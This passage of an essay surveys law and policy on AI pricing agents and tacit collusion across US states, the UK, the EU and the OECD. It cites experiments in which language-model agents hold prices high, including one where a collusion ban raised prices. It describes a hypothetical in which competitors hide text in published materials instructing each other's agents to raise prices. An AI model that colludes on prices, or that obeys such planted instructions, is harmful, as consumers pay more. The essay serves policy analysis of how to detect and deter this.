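The change to court procedure may matter more for independent agents. In federal court, plaintiffs generally have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Under AB 325, a complaint for any violation of the Cartwright Act only has to make a conspiracy plausible. More cases should therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand prompts and price logs. Plaintiffs would still have to prove the conspiracy at trial, and a prompt that only told the agent to maximise profit would help the defendant.

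California also increased its penalties by $5 million for criminal violations and $1 million for civil ones, according to McDermott's *California antitrust law changes underscore deterrence*. These increases have no effect on conduct that is legal.

A later bill, AB 1776, came closer to covering firms that act alone. As first proposed, it would have prohibited unilateral restraints of trade. Wiley's *California Enacts COMPETE Act* (2026) explains that the state senate removed that prohibition and the right of private parties to sue under the new provisions. The governor signed the rest of the bill in September 2026. The enacted law covers a firm that monopolises a market by itself, so it is a poor fit for two sellers of similar size that follow each other's prices.

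#### Rent laws in New York, Connecticut and New Jersey

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's prohibition on algorithmic rental pricing programs goes into effect* (2025). It applies to software that collects prices or other lease data from at least two owners or managers, analyses them and recommends terms to a landlord. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations has made an unlawful agreement.

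That wording does not require the data to be private. On a literal reading, a landlord's own agent could qualify if it read two competitors' advertised rents and suggested a price. But a court might read "collecting" data "from" owners to mean that the owners supplied the data, which would exclude independent agents.

Connecticut's law avoids this ambiguity by covering only nonpublic competitor data. Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a corporation and $100,000 for an individual.

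The New Jersey Legislature's *Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act* (2026) comes closest to prohibiting tacit collusion itself. The version that a committee approved a month before the governor signed the act prohibits both tacit and express agreements between landlords on rents. It defines a tacit agreement as "mutual consent demonstrated without verbal or written communication", and a pattern of conduct can be enough to show that consent. It also covers anyone who uses the same or a substantially similar algorithm to recommend rents to two or more owners, if this facilitates such an agreement. A company that supplied one language model to competing landlords could therefore also be liable.

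Two agents that matched each other's rents for months might meet this test. It would be much harder to say that Tran and Yu's pair consented to anything, because those agents held a price of 2.00 without reacting to each other. The courts will also have to decide whether a landlord consents through software that it told only to maximise profit.

#### Personal data and federal law

Several newer state laws use similar language about algorithms but address a different problem. Maryland's law on food prices, New Jersey's on groceries and Connecticut's rules for 2027 restrict the use of a shopper's personal data to set that shopper's price, so an agent that charges everybody 1.925 would comply. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement of August 2026 also concerns personalised prices.

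Federal courts disagree about whether to treat the alleged use of shared pricing algorithms as automatically unlawful or to weigh its effects. Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted* finds federal legislators less active than state ones. The RealPage settlement doesn't cover agents that use only public prices.

### Guidance in the UK and Europe

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) distinguishes four situations. In the first two, rivals use software to carry out an ordinary cartel or pass confidential information through a shared supplier, and UK law already covers both. In the other two, firms use algorithms that follow price leaders and punish price cuts in predictable ways, or advanced systems that learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. The main prohibition covers the predictable algorithms only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice,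 and the guidance doesn't explain how it would apply to the systems that learn.

The CMA's power to conduct market investigations suits independent agents better, because it may let the CMA remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms had a common understanding. The CMA could then impose some of the remedies already tested in simulations. However, it doesn't fine firms for past prices in a market investigation, so a seller could keep what it earned before the CMA acted.

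The guidance suggests that firms test how an agent responds to different wordings and consider explicit anti-collusion constraints. The testing is more valuable, because a collusion ban made Riemer and colleagues' 7B model charge more.

In the European Union, a firm can't escape liability by blaming its software. Prompers and colleagues quote the Commission's guidelines, which treat an algorithm like an employee working under the firm's direction. Parallel pricing without an agreement or a concerted practice remains lawful, though, whether people or software set the prices.

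The same paper describes a case that would cross the line, in which competitors hide text in their published materials telling each other's agents to raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. Customers would not see the text, but the firms would be coordinating deliberately.

The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) found that many other authorities had given priority to market studies, consultations and raising awareness. It also found that firms' accountability for autonomous algorithms remained largely unresolved in some jurisdictions for lack of precedent. Singapore has gone a little further with a toolkit that helps firms check their own models, as Bristows reports.

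The OECD has recommended asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's behaviour. In a background note on AI and competition for a December 2025 meeting (Thiemann, 2025), the OECD discusses giving authorities audit rights and basing responsibility on design choices and oversight instead of intent.

For pricing agents, the prediction half of that test is becoming easy to meet. After the published experiments, a firm could hardly call high prices unforeseeable if it gave an agent a plain profit goal and never tested it. The prevention half is harder to meet because a remedy that works on one model can fail on another. The test assigns responsibility for an offence, so it doesn't apply where the law doesn't recognise one.

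### Should software face a stricter standard than people?

A petrol station manager may lawfully raise prices after seeing the station across the road do so. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as not in itself unlawful. Opponents of special rules think the same should apply when software makes the decision. The International Center for Law & Economics endorses a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under this test, which independent agents pass, an automated practice is judged by whether it would be legal if a person did it.

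Riemer and colleagues reject the comparison. They argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because it is difficult, unstable and nearly impossible to verify, not because it is harmless. If software makes tacit collusion easy, that reason for tolerating it no longer applies.

The argument depends on how much better machines collude than managers do. People can collude tacitly too, as Perth's petrol companies did when they established a weekly price cycle. Language models vary widely, and GPT-5.4's untreated price index was only 0.18. A law based on the claim that machines collude better would rest on a fact that could change with each new model.

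A sounder reason for separate rules is that software can be tested. Harrington argued in 2018 for prohibiting pricing algorithms that support collusive prices, partly because an authority can examine a program in ways it can't examine a manager's mind. With a language model, the authority would rerun the agent rather than read its reasoning. This justifies requiring extra measures, such as tests and logs, from firms that use software, without necessarily making them liable for prices that a manager could lawfully charge.

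A stricter standard also has to define which tools it covers. New Jersey's act exempts spreadsheets that work without AI and need human analysis, while California's covers any shared methodology, even one that doesn't use a computer. All four pricing-algorithm laws cover recommendations as well as automatic pricing, so a firm can't avoid them just by having a manager approve each price.

### New rules or existing law?

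The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to AB 325. It argued that price-fixing is already illegal whether salespeople or computers arrange it, that pricing algorithms cut costs and help prices respond to demand, and that vague definitions would discourage useful tools. Part of its published criticism concerns the phrase "nonpublic competitor data", which the enacted law does not contain. The law still allows a firm to use a pricing tool it developed for itself.

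California's attorney general supported the bill but agreed that existing law already prohibited price-fixing by algorithm. Much of the dispute over shared software is therefore about how easily buyers should be able to sue. The Chamber's argument is much weaker for independent agents, because there is no conspiracy for existing law to prohibit.

A more careful defence of existing law is that courts can infer coordination from economic evidence, such as market structure and how little prices vary. Riemer and colleagues reply that courts would still have to infer an agreement, and that prices can be high for innocent reasons. The second objection would apply equally to a new statute prohibiting supracompetitive prices.

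Certification would impose costs on every firm that uses an agent, including those whose agents compete. Critics also call it premature while models are changing so quickly, and would rather monitor agents in use and punish violations afterwards. Riemer and colleagues object that this assumes violations are visible. A duty to keep prompts, prices and sales records would partly answer that objection and cost much less than certification. With those records, an authority could replay an agent's decisions and measure its regret. A legislature could impose the duty without first deciding whether tacit collusion by software should be illegal.
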